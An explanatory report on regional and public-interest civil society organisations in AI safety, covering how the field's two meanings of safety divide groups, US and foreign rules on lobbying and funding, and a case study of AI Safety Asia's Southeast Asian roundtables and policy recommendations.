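# Regional and public-interest civil society organisations in AI safety: founding, funding and influence on policy

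## What civil society organisations do in AI safety

Civil society organisations are non-profit bodies outside government and business that work on public issues. In AI safety, they study the risks of AI, advise officials, train people, campaign for laws and sometimes go to court.

Definitions of civil society differ on which groups count. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Civil Society Organizations (CSOs)* excludes business associations, while UN ESCWA's *Civil society organizations* notes that some definitions include private schools, the media and for-profit associations. The World Bank's list, quoted in *Who and what is 'civil society?'* (Jezard, 2018), includes labour unions, professional associations and foundations. For AI, the boundary with industry matters most. A trade association of AI developers may be non-profit and may publish on safety, but it falls outside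 the definition because it acts for businesses. Foundations are harder to classify because the World Bank's list includes them, yet most of the organisations described here deal with them as funders.

### Two meanings of "AI safety"

The phrase "AI safety" has a narrow use and a wide one. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call the narrow use the Catastrophic Conception, in which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. The typical worry is that AI systems far more capable than people will pursue goals that conflict with human ones, and that people will lose control of them. The wide use, which they call the Safety Conception, covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from building and using AI. Such harm includes biased decisions, misinformation, surveillance and loss of privacy, as well as catastrophe.

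*AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) similarly distinguishes "catastrophic" risks, which are improbable but enormous, from "societal" risks such as job losses and misinformation. Not everyone uses the terms this way. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, gives its mission as reducing "societal-scale risks", by which it means dangers on the level of pandemics and nuclear war.

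Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the wide meaning. Their main practical reason is that the boundaries of a field affect which researchers count as its experts, and therefore whom officials invite to advise on "AI safety". If the phrase covers only catastrophe, people who work on discrimination or surveillance may never be invited. This argument is about likely effects, which it does not measure, but it explains why organisations fight over the label. Even the wide meaning does not cover everything that campaigners want. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that questions about who may legitimately hold power over others, or what justice requires for people whom a system has already harmed, are not mainly about reducing harm.

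The split is visible among researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword into "safety" (close to the narrow meaning), "ethics" (present harms and fairness) and a mixture of the two. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. However, 51% of those authors had used keywords from both lists, which suggests a softer division. The study covers academic authors, and organisations that lobby may behave differently.

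Critics of the catastrophic view say it draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms and towards speculative dangers. Engineers reply that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a model. The critics' complaint holds only if both camps draw on the same limited resources, which is plausible for officials' time but less obvious for money, since the two sides have tended to raise it from different donors. The dispute was still going on in autumn 2026, when the AI Now Institute, a US policy research organisation, carried a piece entitled "How the bad science of AI doomerism is good for big business". Other groups try to address both concerns, including the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a non-profit that Purdue University's *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* lists as a partner.

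### Three kinds of body

A *regional body* has a mandate for a particular territory, such as Southeast Asia. A *public-interest body* has a mandate to represent the public, or groups affected by AI, against companies or governments. A *catastrophic-risk group* focuses mainly on very large harms from advanced AI, including loss of human control.

An organisation can be both regional and public-interest, since "regional" refers to the territory it covers and "public-interest" to the people it claims to speak for. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is the clearest example. It covers Europe, and EDRi's *Who we are* sets out a programme against surveillance and the concentrated power of companies and governments. A regional organisation can also take up catastrophic risk, as AI Safety Asia (AISA) does. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Asia (AISA)* lists both catastrophic risks and adverse societal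 impacts among AISA's concerns.

The table lists the territory, mandate and activity of four organisations. The mandates come from the organisations' own descriptions, including the Center for AI Safety's *About us* page and the AI Now Institute's home page.

| Organisation | Territory | Mandate | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Asia | Asia, starting with Southeast Asia | Regional: safe adoption and governance of AI | Convening, research and training |
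| European Digital Rights | Europe | Regional and public-interest: defence of digital rights | Policy analysis and joint advocacy by its members |
| AI Now Institute | No territorial mandate; a US charity | Public-interest: public accountability of the AI industry | Policy research |
| Center for AI Safety | No territorial mandate; San Francisco | Catastrophic-risk: reduction of "societal-scale" risks | Technical research, support for new researchers, advocacy |

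Organisations give themselves this sort of mandate, and nobody elects EDRi or AISA. The basis for the claim varies. EDRi is an association of more than 50 organisations, which can disagree with its Brussels office or leave. AI Now is a research institute whose standing rests on the quality of its work and its refusal of corporate money. For their study of Southeast Asia, Chua and colleagues drew on six AISA roundtables with more than 30 panellists, representing every country in the region. The roundtables are good evidence of contact with officials and experts, but not of authority from them, and the report's recommendations are expressly its authors' own.

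### Where the three kinds came from

Much of the public-interest side of AI safety grew out of digital rights work. According to Digital Watch's *European Digital Rights*, EDRi dates from 2002. It brought together civil and human rights groups concerned with freedoms online. An academic and professional movement for AI ethics developed alongside this digital rights work. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, attribute its rise up to 2020 to worries about autonomous weapons, lost jobs and biased algorithms. AI Now began in 2017, and by 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had invited AI Now's leaders to advise on AI.

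The European Union's AI Act then drew in groups that had not been technology campaigners. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* records that 115 organisations jointly asked for changes to the draft law. The groups that drafted their statement included the European Disability Forum, the criminal justice group Fair Trials, the migrants' rights network PICUM and ANEC, which represents consumers in setting technical standards. The range of groups has remained broad, and the European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* counts 60 supported organisations in 27 countries, more than half of them working on social and environmental justice.

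Catastrophic-risk groups have different and much narrower origins. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. According to Campos and Schiff, the staff came to see that such a system might harm or even extinguish humanity, and in 2005 the institute began working to counter that risk. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford developed similar ideas, and his book *Superintelligence* brought them to a wider public.

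Money and recruits came later, largely through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving and careers to where they do the most good. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute, and from 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy built up the field's largest grant programme. Many people in the movement joined or founded AI companies, which meant the industry listened to its views but also exposed it to the criticism that it was too close to the industry.

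The AI safety movement turned to public policy in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The Center for AI Safety then published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Funders moved more of their grants into governance, and some members of the movement began campaigning publicly. Campos and Schiff still describe the movement as a project led by an elite, in contrast to mass movements such as environmentalism. It had no real equivalent of the coalition of disability, migrant and consumer groups that worked on the AI Act.

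Most regional organisations devoted to AI safety were founded after 2023, partly in response to events that year, when governments began to hold AI safety summits and set up national safety institutes. AISA, for example, was founded in 2024. EDRi is an exception, a much older organisation that came to AI from digital rights. Brookings' *AI Safety and the Global Majority* describes how the governments' efforts continued to under-represent Africa, the Caribbean, Latin America, the Middle East, Oceania and Asia. (The "Global Majority" is the countries often called developing, where most of the world's people live.) A researcher from the ILINA Program represented Africa at a webinar on the subject (Brookings, 2025). Groups with a background in data and communications policy have also taken up AI. LIRNEasia in Sri Lanka and ILDA, an open-data initiative in Uruguay, both collaborated on the *Global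 Index on Responsible AI*, an international survey by Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026).

### Why governments use outside bodies

Most governments buy AI rather than make it. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, comes from a few companies in two countries. In 2025, developers in the United States produced 50 notable models and developers in China produced 30, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by the United Nations University. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese model by only 2.7% in March 2026. Officials in other countries who want to know what such a model can do must ask its developer or find someone who has studied it independently.

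Few states have built the institutions to do that work themselves. Adams and colleagues surveyed 135 countries, covering November 2023 to September 2025. Where a government had a framework (a law, policy, strategy or guideline) on some aspect of responsible AI, they found evidence of any action to implement it in 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. The most common action was a training course or workshop, which 70 countries had run. Only 28 countries had an independent oversight body, and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. The survey did not count technical staff in ministries, and it relied on public evidence, so it may miss expertise that is not publicly documented. Still, a government without an oversight body is unlikely to have many people who can test a developer's claims.

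The need varies even within one region. Chua and colleagues counted at least 45 AI policy documents that Singapore had adopted since 2020, compared with 12 to 23 each for Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. In mid-2025, Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had not yet published a national AI strategy. A regional body that offers the same course or briefing to all eleven countries will cover material that Singapore already knows.

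When governments lack expertise in AI, industry tends to supply it. According to *Lost in Translation* (2025), officials rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it, many of whom have ties to the major suppliers. In the hearings tracked by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of witnesses on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Industry's share rose from 13% to 37%, while academia's fell to 15%. The best argument for civil society advice is that it can come from people who don't sell AI models. But these people have donors, and sometimes a doctrine, so their independence needs checking too.

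Governments do not reliably consult civil society on AI policy. Adams and colleagues found that 73 countries had a national AI policy or an equivalent, but the drafters had consulted civil society in only 37 cases, and 25 policies provided for its continuing participation or oversight. The report gives the number of countries with a working channel for civil society to take part in AI governance as 36 in its summary and 40 in its main text. Both figures are under a third of the sample.

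### The work such a body has to do

The same survey recorded 615 civil society initiatives on responsible AI. The activities it looked for include research, policy engagement, training, public awareness, monitoring and litigation. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) adds convening, or bringing officials, experts and companies together, usually in private, to agree on a problem or a next step. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, complains in a foreword to the survey that the field favours convenings and literacy campaigns because they are measurable, easy to fund and less contested. He would put more money into disclosure, redress and groups willing to challenge those in power, including funders. A new organisation will feel pressure early on to choose the less contested activities.

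Behind any of these activities lies a sequence of practical tasks:

- **Choose a legal form and a place to register.** The choice governs how much the body may lobby, whether it may take part in elections and whether its donors can deduct their gifts.
- **Build a presence in the territory or community it names.** This takes local staff, partners and officials who will return a call.
- **Raise money.** Donors concerned with catastrophe and donors concerned with rights look for different things, and a body that spans both meanings of "AI safety" has to explain itself to each.
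- **Inform officials**, through research, replies to consultations and private meetings.
- **Press for changes in the law**, alone or in coalition, and in some countries through elections.
- **Stay independent** of funders, of the companies it studies and of the governments it advises.
- **Find out whether any of it worked.** The Center for AI Safety reports 600 signatories to its statement and 500 students trained. Those are counts of activity, and a change in policy is much harder to trace to one organisation.

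## Choosing a legal form and a place to register

A founder in the United States has four main options: forming a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, forming an advocacy non-profit under section 501(c)(4), running one of each as a linked pair, or starting as a project under a fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and administers the project's money.

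According to a chart from the IRS, the US federal tax authority, donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3), but the organisation may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) can lobby freely and do some election work, but its donors get no charitable deduction.

| Form | Lobbying | Election work | Deductible gifts | Large donors' names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Limited | Non-partisan only | Yes | Go to the IRS, but not to the public |
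| 501(c)(4) | No cap, if it serves the body's purpose | Yes, but not as the primary activity | No | Stay in the body's own records, open to IRS inspection |
| Linked pair | Each body follows its own rules | Only through the 501(c)(4) | Only to the charity | Each body follows its own rules |
| Sponsored project | Within the sponsor's limit | Non-partisan only | Yes, to the sponsor | As for the sponsor |

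A new group with one rich backer may be classed as a private foundation. The law presumes that a 501(c)(3) is one unless it qualifies as a public charity, usually by showing support from a variety of sources. According to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a private foundation generally pays a 20% tax on anything it spends on lobbying, and the public can see its large donors' names.

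### How much a US charity may lobby

By default, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities. No fixed percentage defines "substantial". The IRS considers all the circumstances, including the time that staff and volunteers spend on lobbying. Chung, an attorney at the research service of the US Congress, notes that courts have accepted lobbying at between 5% and 20% of spending, but also consider how continuous the lobbying is and how central it is to the organisation. A charity can lose its tax exemption for a single year of excessive lobbying. It then owes a tax of 5% of its lobbying spending, and managers who knowingly approved the spending can owe another 5%.

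Most public charities can choose a clearer test, under section 501(h), which measures only money. According to Political Law Briefing (2026), the charity makes this choice by filing a one-page form. The current scale, in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, allows a falling percentage of "exempt purpose" spending. That figure covers programmes, overheads and the lobbying itself, but leaves out the cost of a separate fundraising unit or outside fundraisers. For a charity with $1.2 million of qualifying spending, the calculation is:

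| Band of qualifying spending | Rate | Amount in the band | Lobbying allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $500,000 | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Above $1.5 million | 5% | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$1,200,000** | **$195,000** |

A lower limit applies to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators. The regulation in FindLaw's *Tax on excess lobbying expenditures* sets it at 25% of the overall allowance, so the charity could spend up to $48,750 of its $195,000 on such appeals. It could spend the full $195,000 on lobbying legislators directly.

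If the charity spent $215,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25% tax on the $20,000 above its $195,000 limit, or $5,000. It would owe the same amount if it kept its total within that limit but spent $68,750 on public appeals, which is $20,000 over the separate limit for those. It would lose its exemption only if its average spending over four years exceeded 150% of either limit. If its budget stayed the same, it would have to average more than $292,500 a year on all lobbying or $73,125 a year on public appeals.

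The scale lets small organisations spend a larger share of their money on lobbying than large ones. The allowance stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches at $17 million of qualifying spending, so a charity that spends $50 million can use only 2% of it for lobbying. A founder can't avoid the cap by splitting one charity into several, because the IRS treats charities under common control as a single group.

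Few charities use the spending test. A 2012 law article cited by Chung put the share at under 2% of those eligible. A small AI policy group that works on bills every year would usually do better with this test, because it would know its limit in advance and volunteers' unpaid time wouldn't count toward it. A very large charity has more reason to stay with the default test, under which it might be able to justify spending well above $1 million on lobbying.

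### What counts as lobbying

These limits apply to less of an AI policy group's work than the word "lobbying" suggests. Under the spending test, the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025) treof a message to a legislator as direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. A message to the public generally counts as lobbying only if it also includes a call to action, such as asking readers to contact a senator or giving them a petition to send.

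Non-partisan research is exempt from the lobbying limits even when it takes a position, provided it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own view. A reply to a legislative committee's written request for technical advice is also exempt. Chung explains that contact with executive agencies about matters other than legislation falls outside the limits too. A charity could therefore publish a study of failures in frontier models that recommends compulsory testing, and could discuss testing methods with a government institute, without using its allowance. An email asking supporters to call Congress about a testing bill would count towards the allowance.

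### Election work and donor secrecy

A charity may run a candidates' debate or register voters if it shows no preference, but it may not endorse a candidate. *Religious Organizations and Political Activity*, by Sternal, Klimon and Marino, confirms that this ban still applied to the November 2026 election, despite a court challenge and government signals of new guidance. According to Chung, a voter guide that covers only the issues its publisher cares about may itself indicate bias. An AI charity that scored candidates only on AI would therefore risk breaking the ban, even if it endorsed no one.

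A 501(c)(4) faces fewer restrictions on political work than a 501(c)(3), and lobbying can be its only activity. An IRS ruling lets it take part in lawful political activity as long as its primary activity is promoting social welfare. The ruling sets no percentage, and in 2024 a federal appeals court held that a stricter test applies, in which any substantial purpose outside social welfare disqualifies the organisation. The practical difference is unclear, so a founder who plans heavy election spending needs a lawyer's advice before raising the money.

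Chung points out that a charity that loses its status through lobbying or campaigning generally cannot then become a 501(c)(4). A group that expects to press hard for legislation should therefore set up its advocacy body first.

Neither form requires an organisation to publish its donors' names, unless it is a private foundation. The main difference is in how the organisation can use its money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* accepts that a 501(c)(4) that runs events or polls may have little need to disclose donors, but objects to undisclosed donors when the organisation passes money to super PACs, election committees that must otherwise name their funders. Its example is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) with linked election committees. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group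 Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

Legal form also affects who will fund an organisation. A commenter on *stop donating to ai safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the line between research and advocacy matters more than tax status, since several advocacy groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are 501(c)(3) charities. The original poster agreed, but still considered tax status a useful guide for donors because it shows who else is likely to fund the work.

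### Running a charity beside an advocacy body

An organisation can raise tax-deductible gifts for research through a charity and lobby without limit through a linked 501(c)(4). The US Supreme Court acknowledged this arrangement in 1983, in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*. A group that wanted to lobby heavily as a charity argued that the limit on charities' lobbying violated its freedom of speech. The Court held that Congress had only declined to subsidise the group's lobbying, and noted that the group could lobby as a 501(c)(4) and set up a separate charity for its other work.

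A charity must not subsidise its 501(c)(4) advocacy arm. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Highlights from the 2026 ABA Fall Tax Meeting* (2026) explains that the 501(c)(4) must pay at least its fair share of anything the two bodies share. They can share staff, offices and computer systems, though shared staff are tricky to administer. They should keep their finances, governance, communications and consultants separate. If an employee spends two days of a five-day week working on legislation for the advocacy arm, that arm should pay at least two-fifths of the salary and its share of the overheads. A grant from the charity to the advocacy arm needs particular care, because the IRS may treat a contribution to a body that lobbies as lobbying by the giver.

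Several AI organisations work this way. The Center for AI Safety, for example, is a 501(c)(3), while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a 501(c)(4). The Action Fund describes its aims mainly in terms of national security rather than "societal-scale" risk, and its priorities include US leadership in making AI chips and the prevention of malicious use. The second body can therefore make a different case to lawmakers as well as lobby more. A charity could also do much of the work it lists, such as convening lawmakers and educating officials.

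Another pair consists of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies, and its sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, which does policy research and education. Former congressman Brad Carson and technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded ARI in late 2023, according to ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. ARI's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* presents the split as a way to engage different audiences, and states that the charity, like ARI, takes no money from industry. The U.S. Senate lobbying register lists ARI as both registrant and client, which means it lobbies on its own behalf. Lobbying registration is separate from the tax rules, and a group may have to comply with both.

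A pair of organisations needs two boards, two sets of accounts and staff who always know which one they are working for. For a team of three or four people, one charity that uses the spending test is usually enough. The $195,000 in the worked example above would pay for a good deal of direct lobbying.

### Starting under a fiscal sponsor

Fiscal sponsorship suits a founder who has a grant offer but no organisation to receive it. Under what US lawyers call Model A, the project becomes an internal programme of the sponsor. Donors give to the sponsor for the project, and the sponsor pays the project's bills from a restricted fund. The sponsor typically keeps a percentage to cover its own costs. A project director usually manages the daily work as the sponsor's agent.

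Under Model A fiscal sponsorship, the project is legally part of the sponsor, so the founder gets charitable status without waiting for an application but gives up legal control. The project's lobbying counts towards the sponsor's lobbying limit, and the sponsor can forbid it to lobby. Before any money arrives, the founder should agree in writing with the sponsor on the fee, the project's share of the lobbying limit, and the terms on which the project can leave with its funds.

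Sponsorship has also become a political target. In April 2026 the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Form 990 Transparency Initiative to Expose Hidden Funding* set out a plan to make charities report more about these arrangements in their annual returns. The department called them longstanding and lawful, but cited concerns in Congress that some conceal who runs a project and who controls its money. Bloomberg Government's *Nonprofits Fear Drop in Charity Work After New Trump Policy* (2026) describes fears among left-leaning groups that the administration will use the rules against organisations it dislikes. According to Nonprofit Law Blog, a House bill, H.R. 9721, would go beyond reporting requirements and tax, or deny deductions for, "improper conduit arrangements". Sponsored projects of any political leaning will probably face closer questions about their donors.

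### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In England and Wales, charitable status depends first on an organisation's purposes and only then on how much it campaigns. An organisation that exists to change the law cannot be a charity. In 1981 the High Court refused charitable status to a trust set up by Amnesty International, partly because its purposes included changing the laws of foreign countries. An organisation with a charitable purpose, such as education, may campaign for legal change that supports that purpose. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities there, sets no percentage limit on campaigning. It allows a charity to put most of its resources into political activity for a time, provided that this does not become its reason for existing. As in the United States, charities may not support a political party or candidate.

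A British founder who wants charitable status has to word the organisation's purposes carefully. "To advance public education about the safety of AI" could qualify, but "to secure a ban on superintelligence" could not. A group with the second aim can register as an ordinary non-profit company and give up the tax relief on donations.

The European Union has no charitable status of its own, so a group that lobbies in Brussels registers under the law of a member state. EDRi, for example, is an international non-profit association under Belgian law. The EU's Transparency Register requires disclosure but does not cap lobbying. A group must be on it to meet European commissioners and senior Commission officials. A non-profit on the register must publish its budget and main sources of funding, and name each contributor that gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of its budget. A donor who could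 stay anonymous when giving to a US advocacy body may therefore be named if the same gift goes to a group in Brussels.

### Foreign money and regional bodies in Asia

Singapore inherited the English rule that a political purpose is not charitable. It also allows tax deductions only for gifts to approved recipients, chiefly charities with the status of an Institution of a Public Character, whose activities must benefit the community in Singapore. A body that serves all of Southeast Asia will struggle to meet that condition. Under the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021, the authorities can designate an organisation as politically significant if it pursues a political end in Singapore, which can include a change in the law. The organisation must then report donations and foreign affiliations. Private technical advice to a ministry is unlikely to lead to designation, but a foreign-funded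 campaign for a new AI law might.

India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010 requires a non-profit to register with the Ministry of Home Affairs, or get its prior permission, before accepting a foreign donation. Organisations "of a political nature" may not accept foreign donations, but in 2020 the Supreme Court narrowed that category to groups involved in active or party politics. Amendments in the same year required non-profits to receive foreign donations through an account at one bank branch in New Delhi, capped administrative costs at 20% of the foreign money and banned recipients from passing it on to other organisations.

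That last ban makes funding harder for a regional network. Suppose an American foundation funds a secretariat in Singapore, which wants to support a research institute in Delhi and two smaller groups elsewhere in India. The secretariat cannot give the institute one grant to share with the other two. It must fund all three separately, and each needs its own registration or permission.

Rules on foreign funding affect regional bodies most because their money usually crosses at least one border before it is spent. A national public-interest group can reduce its exposure by raising money at home. A regional body is foreign in every country it covers except the one where it registers, and the officials it hopes to advise may see its funding as a channel for outside influence. This is a reason to prefer research and convening to public campaigns, at least in the early years.

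Under US tax law, however, individual donors generally cannot deduct gifts made directly to a foreign charity. A regional body that wants deductible gifts from them needs its own US charity or a US sponsor that keeps real control over the funds. It can also receive grants through an established organisation in its own region, as AISA did through the DotAsia Foundation.

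## Building a regional body: AI Safety Asia and its counterparts

AI Safety Asia (AISA) began work in 2024. Within two years it had held discussions on all eleven countries of Southeast Asia, published a regional study with a Washington think tank and run a session at an international summit. Its publicly known funding in that time came to $210,000.

### Founders and base

AISA's founders came from business, charity work and AI policy. According to the World Economic Forum's *Tsoi Mang Hin*, AISA's co-founder and chief executive, Edward Tsoi, had led a start-up's Asia-Pacific business. He also founded Connecting Myanmar, a Hong Kong charity that has supported education in Myanmar since 2011, and advised Amnesty International Hong Kong on fundraising as a board member.

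Lyantoniette Chua, another co-founder, had links to both sides of the dispute over what "AI safety" means. The Org's *Lyantoniette Chua* lists a role as course facilitator at the Center for AI Safety, a catastrophic-risk group, and several posts at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which promotes rights and democratic values in AI policy. Supheakmungkol Sarin, AISA's executive director in 2025, has a doctorate in machine learning and previously worked at Google and the World Economic Forum. The Org's *Supheakmungkol Sarin* also lists Sarin as a co-founder, but AISA's 2025 report lists Sarin only as executive director.

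Sources disagree about where AISA is based. Civic Tech Field Guide lists it in Manila, and Chua lives in Metro Manila, but AISA's March 2026 press release has a Hong Kong dateline, and most of Tsoi's other positions are there. AISA is most likely a small team spread over several cities. It calls itself a "global non-profit", but neither the press release nor its 2026 funding proposal gives its legal form or place of registration. A donor or ministry would need to ask, because the place of registration determines which rules on foreign money apply.

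### Three programmes

AISA divides its work into convening, research and training. The training programme began with a 12-week fellowship in AI safety and governance. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy* describes the fellowship as open to junior researchers and government staff, starting with the Philippines and Indonesia.

Officials in the region can also get training from abroad. In December 2025 Clingendael, a Dutch institute of international relations, taught a four-day online course on AI diplomacy to officials and diplomats from ASEAN countries (Clingendael, *ASEAN officials and diplomats deepen regional cooperation on AI diplomacy*, 2026). A foreign institute can run a short course like this without any local presence. A 12-week fellowship costs more per person, but it gives AISA time to get to know officials it may want to call later.

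AISA's main research tool is an online observatory of AI policies in Southeast Asia, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Policy Lab* lists as part of the policy lab. SEA AI Observatory's *Mapping AI Policies Across Southeast Asia* names Shi Hao Lee as the observatory's lead. The document counts that put Singapore far ahead of its neighbours come from this observatory. They include ASEAN-wide documents and policies unrelated to safety, so they are only a rough guide to how much a country has done about AI risk.

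AISA has also proposed RAISE SEA, a scenario platform that would use AI to model disruptions such as an AI arms race, widespread automation of jobs, or accidents caused by systems whose goals differ from those of their designers (Paris Peace Forum, *RAISE SEA*, 2025). Leaders would then work through the scenarios together and write "Preparedness Playbooks".

### Six roundtables

AISA combined convening and research in a series of six roundtables:

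- Indonesia, September 2024
- The Philippines, October 2024
- Singapore, November 2024
- Malaysia and Thailand, January 2025
- Brunei, Laos and Vietnam, February 2025
- Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste, March 2025

All six panels had the theme "AI Safety: X Risks or Spectrum of Risks?" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). AISA invited at least one expert to speak on each country, preferably someone from that country. The panels included officials, academics, business people and civil society representatives, along with some outsiders, such as a policy officer from the European AI Office. Chua and colleagues then drafted a profile of each country from the discussion, filled gaps with published documents, and revised the drafts in response to the panellists' feedback.

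Holding panel events is a good method for an organisation with little money, because each event produces material for a report and introduces AISA to the officials who might read it. More than 1,000 people took part across the series, mostly as listeners. The number of panellists is unclear, because the report's main text gives more than 30, its methods appendix gives 29, and its list of speakers names 25.

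The method also has weaknesses, some of which the authors acknowledge. Civil society panellists talked mostly about government policy and said little about what local groups were doing. The authors suggest there may have been little to report, or that the officials on the panels steered the conversation. Having officials review drafts helps to correct errors but may also soften criticism. AISA also drew some of its speakers from its own circle. The speaker list identifies five as advisers to AISA, including three of the four on the Indonesian panel.

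AISA also polled panellists and listeners on how governments should divide their resources between existential risks, such as extinction, and societal risks, such as job losses and misinformation. Nearly 70% favoured a focus on societal risks. The respondents were students, researchers, industry staff, officials and others who had chosen to attend, so the result reflects the views of AISA's audience, not public opinion in the region.

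### The report and its ten recommendations

AISA and the Brookings Institution published the resulting report, *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, in August 2025. They discussed it at an online event two days later, according to Brookings' *AI safety governance in Southeast Asia* (2025). Two of the three authors worked for AISA and the third, Chinasa Okolo, was a Brookings fellow.

The country profiles show how much governments' concerns differ. Malaysia's government hopes that AI will help it become a high-income country. The Philippines, which has many jobs in outsourced office work, worries more about automation. Vietnam stresses data protection and cybersecurity because of its difficult geopolitical position. Myanmar is in a civil war and Timor-Leste is still building basic services, so both have little capacity to govern AI.

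Many of the countries share problems such as poor data, weak cybersecurity and a shortage of specialists. The paper mainly criticises policy for still concentrating on older systems built for narrow tasks. In mid-2025 only Singapore and Thailand had frameworks for the risks of generative AI, and ASEAN had not yet considered AI agents or artificial general intelligence.

The first four recommendations are for ASEAN in 2025–2028, and the other six are for national governments in 2025–2030.

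| No. | For | Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ASEAN | Make national rules compatible without writing a single framework | A guide to which national standards count as equivalent |
| 2 | ASEAN | Deal pragmatically with outside powers | Separate agreements with Western, Indian and Chinese safety institutes |
| 3 | ASEAN | Set up formal cooperation on safety | A minimum standard for every member, and shared accident data |
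| 4 | ASEAN | Agree a common position on frontier and catastrophic risks | A special taskforce |
| 5 | Governments | Start with cheap, quick measures | Adapting ASEAN's existing guides |
| 6 | Governments | Include frontier AI in risk management | Regular reviews in health, education and national security |
| 7 | Governments | Set priorities by readiness and national strengths | Privacy and cybersecurity laws first, where they are missing |
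| 8 | Governments | Carry out existing policies and collect better data | Secondments to train specialists |
| 9 | Governments | Formalise how they make decisions on AI safety | Conflict-of-interest rules for outside advisers |
| 10 | Governments | Take a larger part in international bodies | Active work on technical standards |

The proposed taskforce is the most ambitious of these ideas. It would watch for new risks, run exercises, help members agree on a position before international talks and supply experts to standards bodies. The proposal places this work at ASEAN level because most governments in the region have few staff to spare for unlikely disasters. To avoid becoming a permanent bureaucracy, the taskforce would close or merge into ASEAN's existing working group on AI unless members renewed it by consensus.

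The paper rates a strategy for catastrophic risk as highly important but only moderately urgent for Southeast Asia. It proposes first bringing every country up to a basic standard of governance. This order fits the countries' limited resources, but it assumes there will be time to develop the strategy afterwards. If a serious incident came early, a government could have a good privacy law but no emergency plan.

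One recommendation, that governments use AISA's observatory as a common reference for comparing their policies, would also make AISA itself more important. The observatory may well be the best tool available, but readers should consider AISA's interest when weighing the recommendation.

### What "the Southeast Asian way" means

Chua and colleagues use the phrase for an approach in which governments adapt foreign models to local conditions, cooperate through ASEAN, involve companies and other outsiders in making policy, and share open-source tools. One such tool is Singapore's SEA-LION, an open language model trained on text in languages such as Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian.

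The approach favours harmonised rules over uniform ones. Suppose a company wants to sell a medical AI system in Singapore and Thailand. In mid-2025 Singapore relied on voluntary guidelines, while Thailand had a draft decree that followed the EU AI Act in regulating by level of risk. Uniform rules would require both countries to adopt the same law. Under harmonised rules, ASEAN would set out which Singaporean tests satisfied which Thai requirements, so the company could use the same evidence in both countries and each country could keep its own system.

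The main reason for this preference is political. ASEAN decides by consensus, so a single member can block a common law, and its members range from Singapore to countries that had no national AI strategy. The paper also suggests a fallback, "ASEAN Minus X", which lets willing members go ahead without the rest. ASEAN already uses it for some economic agreements.

However, harmonisation makes rules easier to compare without making weak ones stronger, and a developer could still choose to operate where the rules are loosest. The proposed minimum standard would help only if members agreed to meet it. The paper acknowledges that, at the time of writing, ASEAN had no binding framework or harmonised system, and its members had not yet endorsed its plan for responsible AI. "The Southeast Asian way" is therefore partly a description of current practice and partly a proposal.

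AISA's advice is also close to what officials in the region already wanted. *Strengthening global AI safety*, which gives a Singaporean view of international cooperation, presents ASEAN's guides as a way to align national frameworks and make them work together. Because of this, officials can accept AISA's advice more easily, but it is harder to tell whether the advice caused any later change.

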